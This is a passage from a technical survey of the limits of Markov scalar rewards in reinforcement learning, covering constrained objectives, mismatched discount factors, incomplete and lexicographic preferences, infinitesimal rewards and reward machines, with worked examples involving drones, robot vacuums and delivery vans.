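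For example, the robot could go north on the first day and south on every later day. The north village then gets 1 and the south village gets 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 1, the same as each village's expected total if the robot flips a coin every morning. MaxMin requires either memory or randomness here, and a stationary policy can be random.

The intuition does fit an objective based on what the villages actually receive. If the robot flips coins, the north's total is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 2, and the lower of the two totals averages only 1/2. Going north once and then always south guarantees that both totals are 1. This objective satisfies Independence because it averages a utility over trajectories, but it violates the axiom about time because the better destination today depends on where the robot went before.

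### Limits on expected returns

A *constrained decision process* has one reward to maximize and one or more others whose expected returns must reach set thresholds. Szepesvári gives the example of a government that wants to limit the spread of a virus while keeping the economy productive. He thinks most problems are easiest to specify this way.

Skalse and Abate take the problem of maximizing a main reward while keeping a second reward at or above a threshold, and turn it into a complete ordering of policies. Policies that reach the threshold are ranked by the main reward. The rest rank below them, in order of how close they come to the threshold. Skalse and Abate prove that no single Markov reward function can represent this ordering except in degenerate cases, such as when every policy reaches the threshold, no policy does, or the two rewards already rank all policies in the same order.

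Bowling and colleagues use a small example to show which axioms such a goal can violate. An agent chooses left (L) or right (R) twice, with these results:

| Choices | Total main reward | Total constrained reward |
|---|---|---|
| LL | 1 | −1 |
| LR | 0 | −1 |
| RL | 1 | −1 |
| RR | 0 | 1 |

The expected constrained reward must be at least 0. An even chance of RL or RR just meets this limit, while LL breaks it, so the gamble is better than LL. If each option is replaced with RR half the time, both meet the limit, but the one that includes LL is now better because its expected main reward is 1/2 and the other's is 1/4. This reversal violates Independence.

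For Continuity, let A be an even chance of RL or RR, B an even chance of LR or RR, and C a certain LR. A and B both meet the limit, and A has the higher main reward. C breaks the limit, so it is the worst of the three. Continuity requires some gamble between A and C to be exactly as good as B. But any chance of C pushes the expected constrained reward below 0 and makes the gamble worse than B, while a gamble with no chance of C is just A, which is better than B. (Bowling and colleagues name RR as the worst option, but their own table shows that RR meets the limit.)

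The following example, adapted from Szepesvári, shows the practical effect of violating Independence. A delivery van starts the day at either a quiet depot or a congested one, and only its first step counts. At the quiet depot, the van always earns a reward of 1 and adds 1 to its safety score. At the congested depot, setting out earns 1 but lowers the score by 1, while waiting earns 0 and leaves the score unchanged. The expected safety score must be at least 0.

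If 75% of days start at the congested depot, the van may set out on a third of those days. If 60% do, it may set out on two thirds of them, and if all do, it must always wait. The right behaviour at the congested depot depends on how often the van starts somewhere else. An ordinary Markov reward never creates this dependence, because there is always a single policy that is optimal from every starting state.

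The usual remedy is to add the safety score, multiplied by a weight λ, to the main reward. If λ is below 1, the van should always set out, and if λ is above 1, it should always wait. The correct weight is exactly 1, but it makes every policy at the congested depot equally good, including those that break the limit, so it doesn't single out the correct policy.

Szepesvári shows that training can still find a solution if λ, and therefore the reward, changes along the way. In his simulation of a one-state problem, the policy settled on the right mixture when λ adjusted faster than the policy, but kept swinging between extremes when the policy adjusted faster. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) shows that stationary rewards also fail for a larger family of goals, which are convex functions of how often a policy visits each state and action. The family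 includes constrained problems and imitating a demonstrator.

People may not accept a policy that randomizes. Szepesvári mentions websites and self-driving cars, where a random decision is hard to explain or to hold anyone accountable for. But ruling out randomization turns the problem from a linear program into one where even finding out whether any deterministic policy meets the limits is NP-hard.

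A limit on an average makes most sense for quantities that add up across runs, such as a fleet's total emissions, where one van's low emissions offset another's high emissions. It seems a poor way to express a concern for safety, since a quiet start on Monday doesn't justify taking risks on Tuesday. A designer who wants every run to be safe has a different goal from limiting an average, so the van example is weak evidence that rewards can't express what people want from a safe vehicle.

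### Objectives with different discount factors

Skalse and Abate's theorem assumes that all the rewards share a discount factor. Suppose instead that a household robot gives equal weight to the wishes of two partners, a patient one with a discount factor of 0.9 per day and an impatient one with a discount factor of 0.5. The robot has time for only one of two jobs, one worth 1 to the patient partner and the other worth 1.5 to the impatient partner. If it acts today, the impatient partner's job is worth more. If it acts tomorrow, the discounted values are 0.9 for the patient partner's job and 0.75 for the impatient partner's. So if the robot decides today which job to do tomorrow, it should choose the patient partner's, but tomorrow the impatient partner's job will be worth more.

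Pitis shows how much value such reversals can lose. In the example, a person gets 0.5 from each day of play, with a discount factor of 0.5, and 0.3 from each day of work, with a discount factor of 0.9. The table gives the total value of four plans.

| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Always play | 1.00 |

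The best plan is to put off work for exactly one day. But someone who replans every morning faces the same table each time, so they put off work again and play forever, which is the worst of the four options.

Pitis proves that no rule for combining objectives avoids this problem in general. Such a rule would have to satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, Pareto indifference and dynamic consistency, the condition that rules out reversals like these. It would also have to give every objective some influence and work for any individual preferences that satisfy the same axioms and dynamic consistency.

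The main step of the proof is short. Suppose two futures differ in value by d₁ for one objective and d₂ for the other. By Harsanyi's theorem, the combined difference is w₁d₁ + w₂d₂. If we put the same step in front of both futures, it becomes w₁γ₁d₁ + w₂γ₂d₂. Dynamic consistency requires the whole difference to shrink by a single factor γ, so

w₁γ₁d₁ + w₂γ₂d₂ = γ(w₁d₁ + w₂d₂)

When two futures differ only under the first objective, d₂ = 0 and the equation gives γ = γ₁. When they differ only under the second, it gives γ = γ₂. The couple's robot would therefore need a discount factor equal to both 0.9 and 0.5. The same argument applies if the discounts vary with the state and action.

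Pitis proposes letting the weights change over time, multiplying each by its own discount factor after every step. In the work and play example, both weights start at 1 and fall to 0.9 for work and 0.5 for play after the first day. A day of work then adds 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 and a day of play adds 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the person sticks to the plan. The reward is no longer Markov in the original states, but it becomes Markov if the state includes one extra number for each objective.

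Under this solution, the whole plan depends only on the first day's preferences. Pitis thinks later preferences should matter too, especially if each period stands for a new generation. He suggests mixing the inherited weights with new ones at every step. In one of his examples, the person gradually comes to prefer a day of play every ten days. If the inherited weights make up 90% of the mixture, the best plan is to play once, work for 14 days and then play every tenth day. By the first day's standards, this plan is worth 3.105, compared with 3.2 for the plan that ignores the later change.

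Pitis also raises the possibility of an objectively correct discount factor that everyone's preferences should share. If there were one, adopting it would remove the problem, but only by overriding people's actual discount factors.

### Incomplete preferences and lists of rewards

Weighted sums also require Alice to know her weights. In the earlier example of the person who can't decide between a well-paid job abroad and a modest one near their parents, suppose the job abroad scores 8 for money and 2 for family, and the job at home scores 3 and 7. If money has a weight of 0.7 and family 0.3, the job abroad is better, by 6.2 to 4.2. If the weights are swapped, the job at home is better, by 5.8 to 3.8. Someone who considers every weighting between these two reasonable has no preference between the jobs. Raising the money score for the job abroad to 9 doesn't change this, because the job at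 home is still better when family has a weight of 0.7.

Aumann showed that a preference without Completeness can still have a utility function that agrees with every comparison the person makes, but the function also ranks pairs the person leaves undecided. Later economists represented such preferences exactly, using a *set* of utility functions. One option is at least as good as another if and only if every function in the set ranks it at least as high.

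Whether incompleteness is a problem for rewards depends on the standard we choose. Abel and colleagues allow partial orderings, so a reward succeeds if it matches the comparisons Alice has stated. In the example, any weighting within the range does this. Skalse and Abate require an ordering of every pair, which excludes incomplete preferences. Incompleteness seems less serious than the family's menu problem, because the reward never conflicts with Alice's stated preferences. But it also ranks pairs that she left unranked, and an agent trained on it cannot tell which ones those were.

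Miura instead uses several rewards as minimum requirements. A policy is acceptable if its return under each reward reaches a threshold. This solves the problem of the family that refuses to eat the same dish twice in a day, at least for deterministic policies. Let one reward give 1 for every soup and another give 1 for every pasta, and require a return of at least 1/2 from each. With γ = 1/2 as before, soup for lunch and pasta for dinner returns 4/3 for soup and 2/3 for pasta, and the reverse menu returns 2/3 and 4/3, so both are acceptable. Serving the same dish at both meals fails because the return for the other dish is 0.

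Miura proves that such a list of rewards and thresholds exists for any set of acceptable deterministic policies, provided that no unacceptable policy behaves identically to an acceptable one. Each distinct deterministic behaviour is a corner of the region of visit counts, so it can't be an average of others. A flat surface can therefore separate any unacceptable policy from all the acceptable ones, and each surface corresponds to one reward and its threshold. The list needs at most one reward per unacceptable policy, but that could still be billions of rewards.

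The guarantee doesn't cover policies that randomize. A robot that flips a coin before every meal has a return of 1 for each dish and so passes the family's test, yet it serves the same dish twice on half of all days. No other list would help, because the robot's visit counts are exactly halfway between those of the two acceptable menus. Bowling and colleagues add that any expressive power gained from multidimensional rewards requires violating at least one of their axioms.

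### Whether a single number is enough

Silver, Singh and colleagues wrote in *Reward is enough* that a scalar reward "can represent weighted combinations of objectives". Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reply in *Scalar reward is not enough* that weighted combinations leave out many of the trade-offs an agent might need. They propose *vector rewards*, with a separate number for each objective. They accept that a scalar reward is enough to develop some abilities, such as knowledge and imitation, but argue that others, including social intelligence and the full human use of language, involve conflicting objectives.

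Their main technical argument is that some good compromises lose under every weighting. Suppose three plans for a town score (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10) on jobs and parks. If the weights add to 1, the compromise always scores 4, while the better of the extremes scores at least 5. The compromise therefore never wins, although no other plan is at least as good on both.

How convincing this argument is depends on how residents view gambles. A coin flip between the extremes has expected scores of (5, 5), which beats the compromise on both objectives. If only expected scores matter, the town should flip the coin. But the flip will leave the town with either no parks or no jobs, so residents who need some of each have good reason to choose (4, 4). Their preference can satisfy all four axioms about gambles, even though its utility isn't a weighted sum of the two scores.

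Vamplew and colleagues also argue that vector rewards make it easier to adapt. If electricity becomes more expensive, a taxi that has learned about time and energy separately can switch to new weights almost immediately. A taxi that has only received the combined reward can't separate the contribution of each. This is a good practical reason to keep the rewards separate, but it concerns how quickly an agent learns, not what a reward can represent.

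Vamplew and colleagues find further support in biology. Natural selection favours a single outcome, reproductive success, but animals have many drives that work on different time scales. Pain calls for an immediate response, while hunger can wait for hours or days. From this they conclude that a single reward signal could not combine such drives. Pitis's theorem supports this conclusion if the reward must be Markov in the animal's original states. But if the state also includes a record of how the weights have changed, a single signal can combine objectives with different discount factors.

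A defender of scalar reward can answer that any actual choice fixes a trade-off. A list of numbers doesn't determine which action to take, so an agent with several objectives still needs a way to rank its options. When the taxi skips a charging stop to arrive on time, it has ranked the minutes saved above the energy. Vamplew and colleagues agree that an agent needs such a ranking, since they assume it maximizes some utility that depends on all its objectives.

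But the exchange rate implied by one choice may not hold for the next. The delivery robot might favour whichever of the north and south has received less food so far, in which case no single pair of weights explains all its decisions. A Markov reward combines the objectives at every step and then adds up the results, whereas MaxMin adds up each objective first and then combines the totals. Skalse and Abate's theorem implies that the two approaches rank all policies alike only if the rule for combining the totals is equivalent to a weighted sum.

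The defender's answer is also weak when preferences are incomplete, because a person can choose without having settled on a trade-off. Someone undecided between the two jobs might swap the job abroad at the higher salary for the one at home, then swap that for the job abroad at the original salary. Neither swap went against their preferences, but they end up with the same job for less money. Committing to fixed weights would prevent this, which is an argument for a scalar reward. However, remembering the better offer and refusing a worse version of it would also prevent it.

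## Absolute priorities and non-Archimedean preferences

Some people refuse to trade one goal for another at any rate, unlike people who can't decide between two jobs because they have no settled exchange rate between money and family. The operator of a delivery drone, for example, might hold that no gain justifies any added risk of a crash, so profit matters only in choosing between equally safe flights. This is a *lexicographic ordering*, which works like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same.

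The operator's rule violates Continuity, as does the commuter's refusal to accept any risk of an accident for better coffee. A gamble between a profitable flight and a crash is worse than an unprofitable safe flight if it carries any chance of a crash, and better if it carries none, so no such gamble is equally good. Such preferences are called *non-Archimedean* because they violate an analogue of Archimedes' assumption that enough copies of a short length, laid end to end, exceed any longer one. Under the operator's rule, no amount of profit outweighs a loss of safety.

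### Why one number cannot rank every combination

Suppose a function u gave every combination of safety and profit a number, in the operator's order. For each level of safety s, u(s, 1) would be higher than u(s, 0), which leaves an interval between them. The intervals for different levels of safety can't overlap, because the safer combination always gets the higher number. Every interval contains a fraction, so every level of safety would have a fraction of its own. But we can put all the fractions in a numbered list, and Georg Cantor proved that no such list can include every number between 0 and 1. So there are more levels of safety than fractions, and u can't exist.

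The argument needs a continuous range of safety levels, which an agent can produce by randomizing. Skalse and Abate prove that, apart from some degenerate cases, no Markov reward reproduces a lexicographic policy ordering, even in a single environment. The result requires at least two rewards that each distinguish between some policies and that rank the policies neither identically nor in exactly opposite orders.

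This follows from the theorem about weighted sums. If two policies are equally safe but one is more profitable, a weighted sum ranks them correctly only if profit has a positive weight. If the more profitable policy is then made less safe by a small enough amount, its weighted sum is still higher, but the operator now prefers the other policy.

### Lists of utilities

In 1954, the mathematician Melvin Hausner showed that most of expected utility theory still holds without Continuity. *Formal Power Series Representations in Probability and Expected Utility Theory* (2025) recounts that von Neumann and Morgenstern had briefly considered lexicographic utility before Hausner, and that he had worked out the underlying mathematics with James Wendel in 1952.

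Hausner proved that a preference satisfying Completeness, Transitivity and Independence has a utility function whose values are lists of numbers. The utility of a lottery is still the average utility of its outcomes, calculated separately for each place in the list. We compare two lists lexicographically. For the drone operator, the list could be the probability of no crash, followed by the expected profit.

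*Beyond Scalar Rewards* states the theorem with lists of finite length. This is correct if there are finitely many outcomes, since n outcomes never need more than n − 1 places. But Nakamura (2000), in *Lexicographic Quasilinear Utility*, points out that in general Hausner's axioms lead to infinite lists. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2017), in *Representation of strongly independent preorders by vector-valued functions*, prove that the priorities can form any ordered set, even one with a further priority between any two.

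The difference matters in reinforcement learning because even one kind of event can produce infinitely many trajectories. Suppose an archivist judges scanning robots by how many pages they damage, looking first at the probability of no damage, then of exactly one damaged page, then of exactly two, and so on. This preference satisfies Hausner's three axioms. It also satisfies Memorylessness, because putting one damaged page in front of two lotteries adds 1 to every count without changing how the archivist ranks the lotteries. But each possible count needs its own place in the list, so no finite list is long enough.

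The archivist is therefore a counterexample to the general theorem in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* that guarantees a finite list for preferences over sequences. One repair is to add an axiom that limits the number of priorities. Nakamura gives one for any limit n, and it reduces to ordinary Continuity when n is 1. Another repair is to assume Temporal γ-indifference with a constant γ. The utility of a trajectory is then a discounted sum of the utilities of its steps, so a finite list is enough if there are finitely many kinds of step.

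### Rewards that put safety first

With a finite list, the theorem in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* has the same form as the earlier one for single numbers. If a step e comes before a trajectory τ, then

u(e·τ) = r(e) + Γ(e)u(τ)

Here r(e) is a list of rewards and Γ(e) is a matrix, which is a square table of multipliers. The matrix is *triangular*, with positive numbers on its diagonal and zeros above it. (It is all zeros if nothing after e makes any difference.) For two priorities, the formula becomes

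u₁(e·τ) = r₁ + a·u₁(τ)

u₂(e·τ) = r₂ + b·u₁(τ) + c·u₂(τ)

where a and c are positive and b can be any number. Safety can affect the second line without changing any comparison, because the second line matters only when safety is tied. Profit can't appear in the first line, or a large enough profit would outweigh a risk.

Hausner's theorem doesn't determine how many priorities a person has. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* settles this for one case with an axiom called *Safety First*, under which any lottery with a positive chance of a particular catastrophe is worse than every lottery without it. Continuity still holds among the safe outcomes. *Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory* contains an earlier theorem of this kind, including a version for incomplete preferences.

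Two numbers are then enough. A safe outcome has the utility (0, v), where v is its ordinary utility, and the catastrophe has the utility (−1, 0). The first number for a lottery is therefore minus the probability of catastrophe. If we add Memorylessness, every step that doesn't end the run satisfies

u(e·τ) = (u₁(τ), (1 + u₁(τ))r(e) + γ(e)u₂(τ))

Suppose a robot vacuum earns 3 for a step of cleaning near a staircase, with a multiplier of 0.5. The rest of the run has a 1% chance of a catastrophic fall and a second utility of 10. The utility of the whole run is then (−0.01, 0.99 × 3 + 0.5 × 10) = (−0.01, 7.97). The cleaning adds only 2.97 because a later fall would cancel its value.

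This formula does not discount the probability of catastrophe. A fall in ten years counts as much as a fall today, because the axiom treats all catastrophes as equally bad. In an endless run, a policy with a 1% risk of catastrophe every day and a policy with a 2% risk are both certain to end in catastrophe eventually. Both therefore have the utility (−1, 0) in the limit, which is odd because the first lasts twice as long on average. Bowling and colleagues' rule, which ranks policies by which one stays ahead from some point on, would favour the first policy, because its total risk is lower after any number of days.

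### The best policies under strict priority

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* proves that a finite environment with lexicographic rewards has a stationary deterministic policy that is optimal from every starting state. To find it, we keep only the actions in each state that are best for the first priority. From those, we keep only the actions that are best for the second priority, and so on.

Constrained problems lack this property. In the earlier constrained example, the van could set out from a congested depot more often if it started more of its days at a quiet one. If safety has strict priority instead, the van always waits at the congested depot, however often it starts there. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* attributes this difference to Independence, which lexicographic problems satisfy and constrained ones violate.

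The proof assumes that every diagonal entry of the matrix is below 1, which excludes the Safety First formula, whose first diagonal entry is exactly 1. The conclusion still holds for that formula if the multipliers for reward are below 1. An agent keeps its best achievable chance of safety as long as it never takes an action that lowers that chance. It can therefore discard those actions first and then maximize discounted reward using the rest.

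A constraint that allows no risk leads to the same choice as strict priority for safety if some policy is risk-free. If every policy carries some risk, the constraint rules them all out, while a lexicographic agent picks the least risky.

### Whether a large weight is enough

An engineer might reply that we can keep a single reward and simply give safety an enormous weight. Suppose a drone makes one flight and can take one of three routes:

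| Route | Probability of no crash | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| River | 0.99 | 5 |
| City | 0.98 | 100 |
| Railway | 0.989 | 1,000 |

If only the river and the city are available, the river is safer by 0.01 and the city earns 95 more, so a weight on safety above 95/0.01 = 9,500 ranks the river first. When the railway opens, the river is safer than the railway by only 0.001 and earns 995 less, so the weight must exceed 995/0.001 = 995,000 to keep the river first.

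We can find a large enough weight this way for any finite set of policies. It also gives the right *best* policy when the drone may randomize, because the score of a random choice is an average of the routes' scores, which can't exceed the highest one. The engineer is correct if all we want is the right optimum in a known environment like this one.

The engineer's weight misranks some randomized policies. Suppose the weight is 1,000,000 and a drone takes the river route with probability 0.91 and the city route otherwise. Its chance of avoiding a crash is 0.9891 and its expected profit is 13.55. The operator prefers this policy to the railway because it is safer by 0.0001. But the extra safety adds only 100 to its score, while the railway's expected profit is about 986 higher. A larger weight would correct this comparison, but it would misrank another random mixture that is safer than the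 railway by an even smaller margin.

The weight also depends on the environment, as the new railway shows. A designer can choose it in advance only if profit varies by at most some amount B and any two policies that differ in safety differ by at least some amount δ. Any weight above B/δ then works in every environment. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) uses large gaps between weights to prioritize four safety goals, such as deferring to humans and keeping the off switch accessible, over a bounded task reward. The bound gives B, but probabilities can differ by arbitrarily small amounts, so no δ covers every small risk.

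Discounting can make the engineer's plan fail. Suppose one drone has a 1% chance of crashing immediately and is safe afterwards, while another is certain to crash after 100 steps. Under Safety First, the first drone is far better. But with γ = 0.9, discounting multiplies the second drone's penalty by 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003, so its expected penalty is much smaller than the first drone's, whatever the weight.

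Large weights may also cause trouble in training. *LexiSafe* (2026) trains agents on previously collected data and optimizes their objectives one after another. In one set of experiments, it reduced crashes first, then speeding, and then improved the reward. A standard algorithm with a weighted sum of the same objectives never became as safe, and raising the weight on crashes did not reliably reduce violations. This is a single comparison, and it doesn't show that the weighted reward represents the priorities incorrectly, because an algorithm may fail to find the safest policy even if the reward ranks it first.

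### When the second objective never matters

So far, we have assumed that the drone must fly. If the operator can leave it on the ground, where it can't crash, strict priority requires leaving it there, however valuable the delivery. Even among flights, two routes are rarely exactly equally safe, so profit would almost never affect the choice. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* acknowledges that lexicographic objectives suit only goals that we can't trade off, and that such cases may be uncommon in practice.

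There are also arguments for allowing such preferences. McCarthy and colleagues give the common example of someone who refuses to accept any chance of being tortured to death in return for an extra dollar. It seems harsh to call this person irrational. Yet many people would drive across town to save a few dollars, even though driving carries a small chance of a horrible death. This suggests that the refusal may partly reflect how hard it is to imagine a tiny probability.

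Their argument from indecision is more subtle. A person who can't choose between two jobs usually prefers either one to unemployment. Continuity has two standard versions, which are equivalent if Completeness holds. Without Completeness, accepting both versions would imply that if each job is comparable with unemployment, the two jobs are comparable with each other. Anyone who allows this kind of indecision therefore has to reject at least one version.

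Strict priority works best for rules that an agent can follow with certainty. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes an agent that first minimizes its violations of explicitly written norms and then maximizes its reward. If many policies break no norms, they tie exactly, and the agent chooses among them by reward. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) proposes a ranking of moral requirements for AI systems, in which lower levels apply only once the higher ones are satisfied. It acknowledges that such a ranking is substantially harder to apply when instructions are vague and outcomes uncertain.

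### Slack and thresholds

A natural remedy is to treat small differences in safety as ties. Suppose the operator ignores differences of up to 0.001, and three flights have these values:

| Flight | Probability of no crash | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9990 | 1 |
| Y | 0.9984 | 2 |
| Z | 0.9978 | 3 |

Y beats X on profit, and Z beats Y on profit, but X beats Z on safety because their safety difference is 0.0012. These preferences form a cycle, which violates Transitivity.

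Algorithms can avoid the circle by comparing every option with the best one available. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025), for example, keeps every action whose value on the first objective is within a small tolerance of the best, then optimizes the next objective among them. With this rule, the operator chooses Y from the three flights because Z is too far below X to be kept. If X is cancelled, the operator chooses Z over Y, so no fixed ranking of the flights can produce both choices.

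Slack can also build up over time. An agent that gives up 0.001 of safety on each of 100 steps may lose almost 0.1 in total.

The other common remedy is a threshold. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* describes a version in which the agent keeps every action that is good enough on the first objective, then moves on to the second. If no action is good enough, it keeps only the best. Applying this rule to whole policies, with two objectives, gives the ordering that Skalse and Abate built from a constrained problem. The threshold therefore violates Independence, which strict priority satisfies.

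Someone also has to choose the threshold. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* considers thresholds more controversial than strict priority because the choice may be somewhat arbitrary. *LPPG-RL* (2025) criticizes earlier algorithms because their thresholds depend on the scale of the rewards and need repeated tuning. Still, a drone operator who accepts a crash risk of one in a million can make deliveries. The extra violation seems acceptable if the alternative is a drone that never flies.

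### Infinite and infinitesimal rewards

A single reward from a larger number system can replace the list. Let ε be an *infinitesimal*, a number greater than 0 but smaller than every positive real number. A reward of safety + ε × profit then ranks flights exactly as the list does, since no finite amount of profit can make up for a difference in safety.

Alexander (2020) considers several such systems in *The Archimedean trap*. The simplest consists of *formal Laurent series*, which are sums of powers of ε, including negative powers such as 1/ε that are infinitely large. This allows a penalty of −1/ε for an outcome such as the death of a patient. A 1% chance of death then has an expected penalty of −0.01/ε and a 50% chance has −0.5/ε, so the agent still prefers the smaller risk. With a penalty of minus infinity, the two risks would be equally bad.

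Alexander goes further and argues that reinforcement learning with real-valued rewards will probably not lead to artificial general intelligence. He imagines an endless series of songs, each significantly more beautiful than the last, and one more song that is significantly more beautiful than all of them. If every significant improvement must raise the reward by at least some fixed positive amount, the rewards in the series eventually exceed the reward for the final song, however large it is. Real numbers therefore can't measure such beauty accurately. He gives a similar example with mathematical theories of increasing strength for readers who doubt that beauty works this way.

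The argument depends heavily on the fixed amount r. Rewards of 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on for the series, and 1 for the final song, order everything correctly. The improvements become smaller, but this violates none of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. An example Alexander takes from John Stuart Mill serves his purpose better. Mill thought that people would not give up certain pleasures for any quantity of lesser ones.

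Alexander also responds to the claim that a large finite reward can replace an infinite one. An agent can press a red button, which always gives a reward of 1, or a blue button, which gives an infinite reward on its 1st, 2nd, 4th and 8th presses, and so on, doubling each time, and nothing on other presses. If we replace the infinite reward with 1,000,000, then after the 1,048,576th blue press, the next blue reward is another 1,048,576 presses away, and the agent would earn more by pressing red that many times. It therefore switches to red, even though an infinite reward would be worth the wait.

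The designer could let the prizes grow with the waiting times, but Alexander objects that this amounts to writing the correct actions into the reward. His example doesn't contradict the engineer's success on the drone routes, because the number of blue presses has no limit. Including that number in the state creates infinitely many states, and there may be no single weight that works for all of them.

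Even if some tasks need infinite rewards, the conclusion about AGI doesn't follow. An agent could learn from ordinary rewards to understand instructions, and then attempt a task that ordinary rewards can't express.

The larger number systems also have problems. Laurent series include 1/ε, 1/ε² and so on, but nothing greater than all of these, so Alexander thinks they are too limited for AGI. The *hyperreal numbers* are rich enough, but constructing them requires an object that mathematicians can prove exists but can never write down explicitly. He considers the *surreal numbers* the most promising, though hardly practical. They contain all the well-known systems of this kind. He also suggests training agents on comparisons instead of numbers. This avoids the problem only if the method doesn't begin by fitting a real-valued reward to the comparisons.

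Lehmann's *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* uses infinite utilities differently. Lehmann considers a patient with weeks to live who can have an operation that leads either to a long and happy life or to immediate death. He argues that choosing the operation isn't irrational, however small its chance of success, and represents this choice by making the utility of a long life infinite.

He also ignores any difference that is infinitesimal compared with the total. Someone who enters a lottery for a holiday in Hawaii may then be indifferent to whether the losers get a free magazine, although they would like the magazine on its own. This violates Independence. It also gives the second objective even less influence than a lexicographic ordering would, where the magazine would break ties.

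Infinitesimals can also appear in the probabilities. *Surreal Decisions* (2021) defends such degrees of belief as coherent. Halpern's *Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability* (2018) proves that, with finitely many states, probabilities that allow infinitesimals are equivalent to lists of ordinary probabilities in order of priority. If a crash has a utility of −1/ε and a probability of 50ε, its expected loss is 50, and a profit of 100 is worth the risk. The drone operator could then make deliveries while still regarding a crash as infinitely bad. But the chance of a crash would have to be smaller than every positive ordinary fraction, which the operator could not establish from flight records.

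## Extending the state or the objective to represent more

Infinite rewards can express absolute priorities, but they can't express the family's refusal to eat the same dish twice in a day, because the robot cook's state at dinner doesn't include what it served for lunch. *State augmentation* keeps ordinary rewards and adds a record of the past to the state, so that a reward that depended on the past becomes Markov.

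### Remembering the first action

Suppose a robot on a grid should always move in the same direction, and runs can start in any square. No Markov reward can represent this task when the state is only the robot's square, but one can if the state also includes the robot's first action. The reward is 1 for the first step and for every later step that repeats the first action, and 0 otherwise. A robot that never turns gets 1 on every step, whatever its starting square and direction, and a robot that turns gets less.

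Storing the latest action in the state instead of the first would also make going straight optimal, with a reward of 1 for the first step and for each repeated action. But the choice of which action to store affects how the reward ranks mistakes. Suppose γ = 1/2 and the robot turns on its third step, then goes straight in the new direction. Its return is 1 + 1/2 = 3/2 if the state holds the first action, because it gets no reward after the second step, but 2 − 1/4 = 7/4 if the state holds the latest action, because it misses only the third reward.

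Augmentation also gives the robot new policies, because its choices can now depend on the record. It can set off in different directions from different squares and then keep going, which none of the four policies in the original task could do. The designer therefore has to rank more policies, though the new ones are harmless here because they also go straight.

Recording the first action adds relatively few states. On a grid of 100 squares, there are four possible first actions, plus the case where the robot hasn't moved yet, so 100 states become 500. A designer who doesn't know which part of the past matters might record the last k actions instead, which multiplies the number of states by the number of actions to the power k. With three actions and ten steps, the factor is 59,049. A learner that treats each state separately would visit most of them too rarely to learn much about them.

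### Rewards written as statements about the past

Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1996), in *Rewarding Behaviors*, let the designer describe the relevant past and leave the choice of states to an algorithm. One of their examples is a robot that should earn a reward for delivering coffee only if someone has asked for it. The designer writes each reward as a statement in a logic with words such as *previously*, *once* (at some point so far) and *since*. For instance, the robot could earn a reward whenever this is true:

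coffee now, and previously (no coffee since a request)

This rewards the first delivery after a request but not a second one.

Writing rewards this way shows that even a simple goal like "reach G" can have several meanings, some of which Bacchus and colleagues list. The agent could earn a reward at every step where G holds, which encourages it to keep G true. It could instead earn one only the first time G holds, at every step from then on, or at most once every k steps when G holds.

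The algorithm works backwards to find what the state must record. Suppose the robot earns a reward for delivering coffee exactly two steps after a request. Checking this now requires the previous state to have recorded whether there was a request one step before it. The algorithm adds this fact to the state and repeats the process until no more facts are needed. If the original state records only whether there is a request and whether there is coffee, the four states become 12, compared with 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 if the two previous states were kept in full.

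A single bit is enough to record whether the agent has ever reached G, however long the run. But if coffee must arrive exactly n steps after each request, the robot has to remember which of the last n steps had requests, and there are 2ⁿ possibilities. Any choice of states must distinguish all of them, because each calls for deliveries at different times.

Later work turned such statements into *automata*, simple devices with a finite number of internal states. In *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces* (2017), each reward formula has its own automaton, and the new state combines the original state with the current state of every automaton. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) objects that such constructions need complete knowledge of the environment and the reward. Its agents start without knowing what earns a reward and use a standard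 algorithm to infer an automaton from their past runs.

### A reward machine for one step of cleaning

Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced *reward machines* in 2018. A reward machine is an automaton whose reward at each step depends on its internal state and on what just happened. For example, the following machine produces the rewards we calculated earlier for the owner who wants the vacuum to clean for exactly one step.

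| Machine state | If the vacuum cleans | If it does anything else |
|---|---|---|
| Not cleaned yet | Reward 3, go to "cleaned once" | Reward 0, no change |
| Cleaned once | Reward −2, go to "cleaned more" | Reward 0, no change |
| Cleaned more | Reward 0, no change | Reward 0, no change |

If the vacuum moves out, cleans twice and moves back, it receives rewards of 0, 3, −2 and 0. Without discounting, the total is 1, which is the utility this owner assigns to a run with more than one step. The augmented state pairs the vacuum's location with the machine's state, so there are six states instead of two. An optimal policy is to move out, clean once, move back and stay on the dock. On the floor, this policy takes different actions before and after cleaning, so it isn't stationary in the original two states.

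*Reward Machines* (2020), a longer paper on the same idea, notes that a machine with only one state is an ordinary Markov reward. It also notes that reward machines can only distinguish histories by patterns that a finite memory can recognize. The machine above counts to two, and a larger one could count to 200, but none can keep an unlimited count. A reward machine therefore can't check whether the vacuum has returned to its dock exactly as many times as it has cleaned, unless the length of the run is limited.

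Abel and colleagues ended their 2021 paper by proposing further work on rewards that depend on history. Abel, Barreto and colleagues pursued this in *Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent* (2022). According to Bowling and colleagues, that paper showed that a simple way of constructing states resolves the two-state example behind the family's menu. If the state at dinner includes lunch, the robot can receive 1 for a dinner that differs from lunch and 0 otherwise. With γ = 1/2, both acceptable menus have a return of 2/3 and both unacceptable ones have a return of 0, so the reward passes even the strict test.

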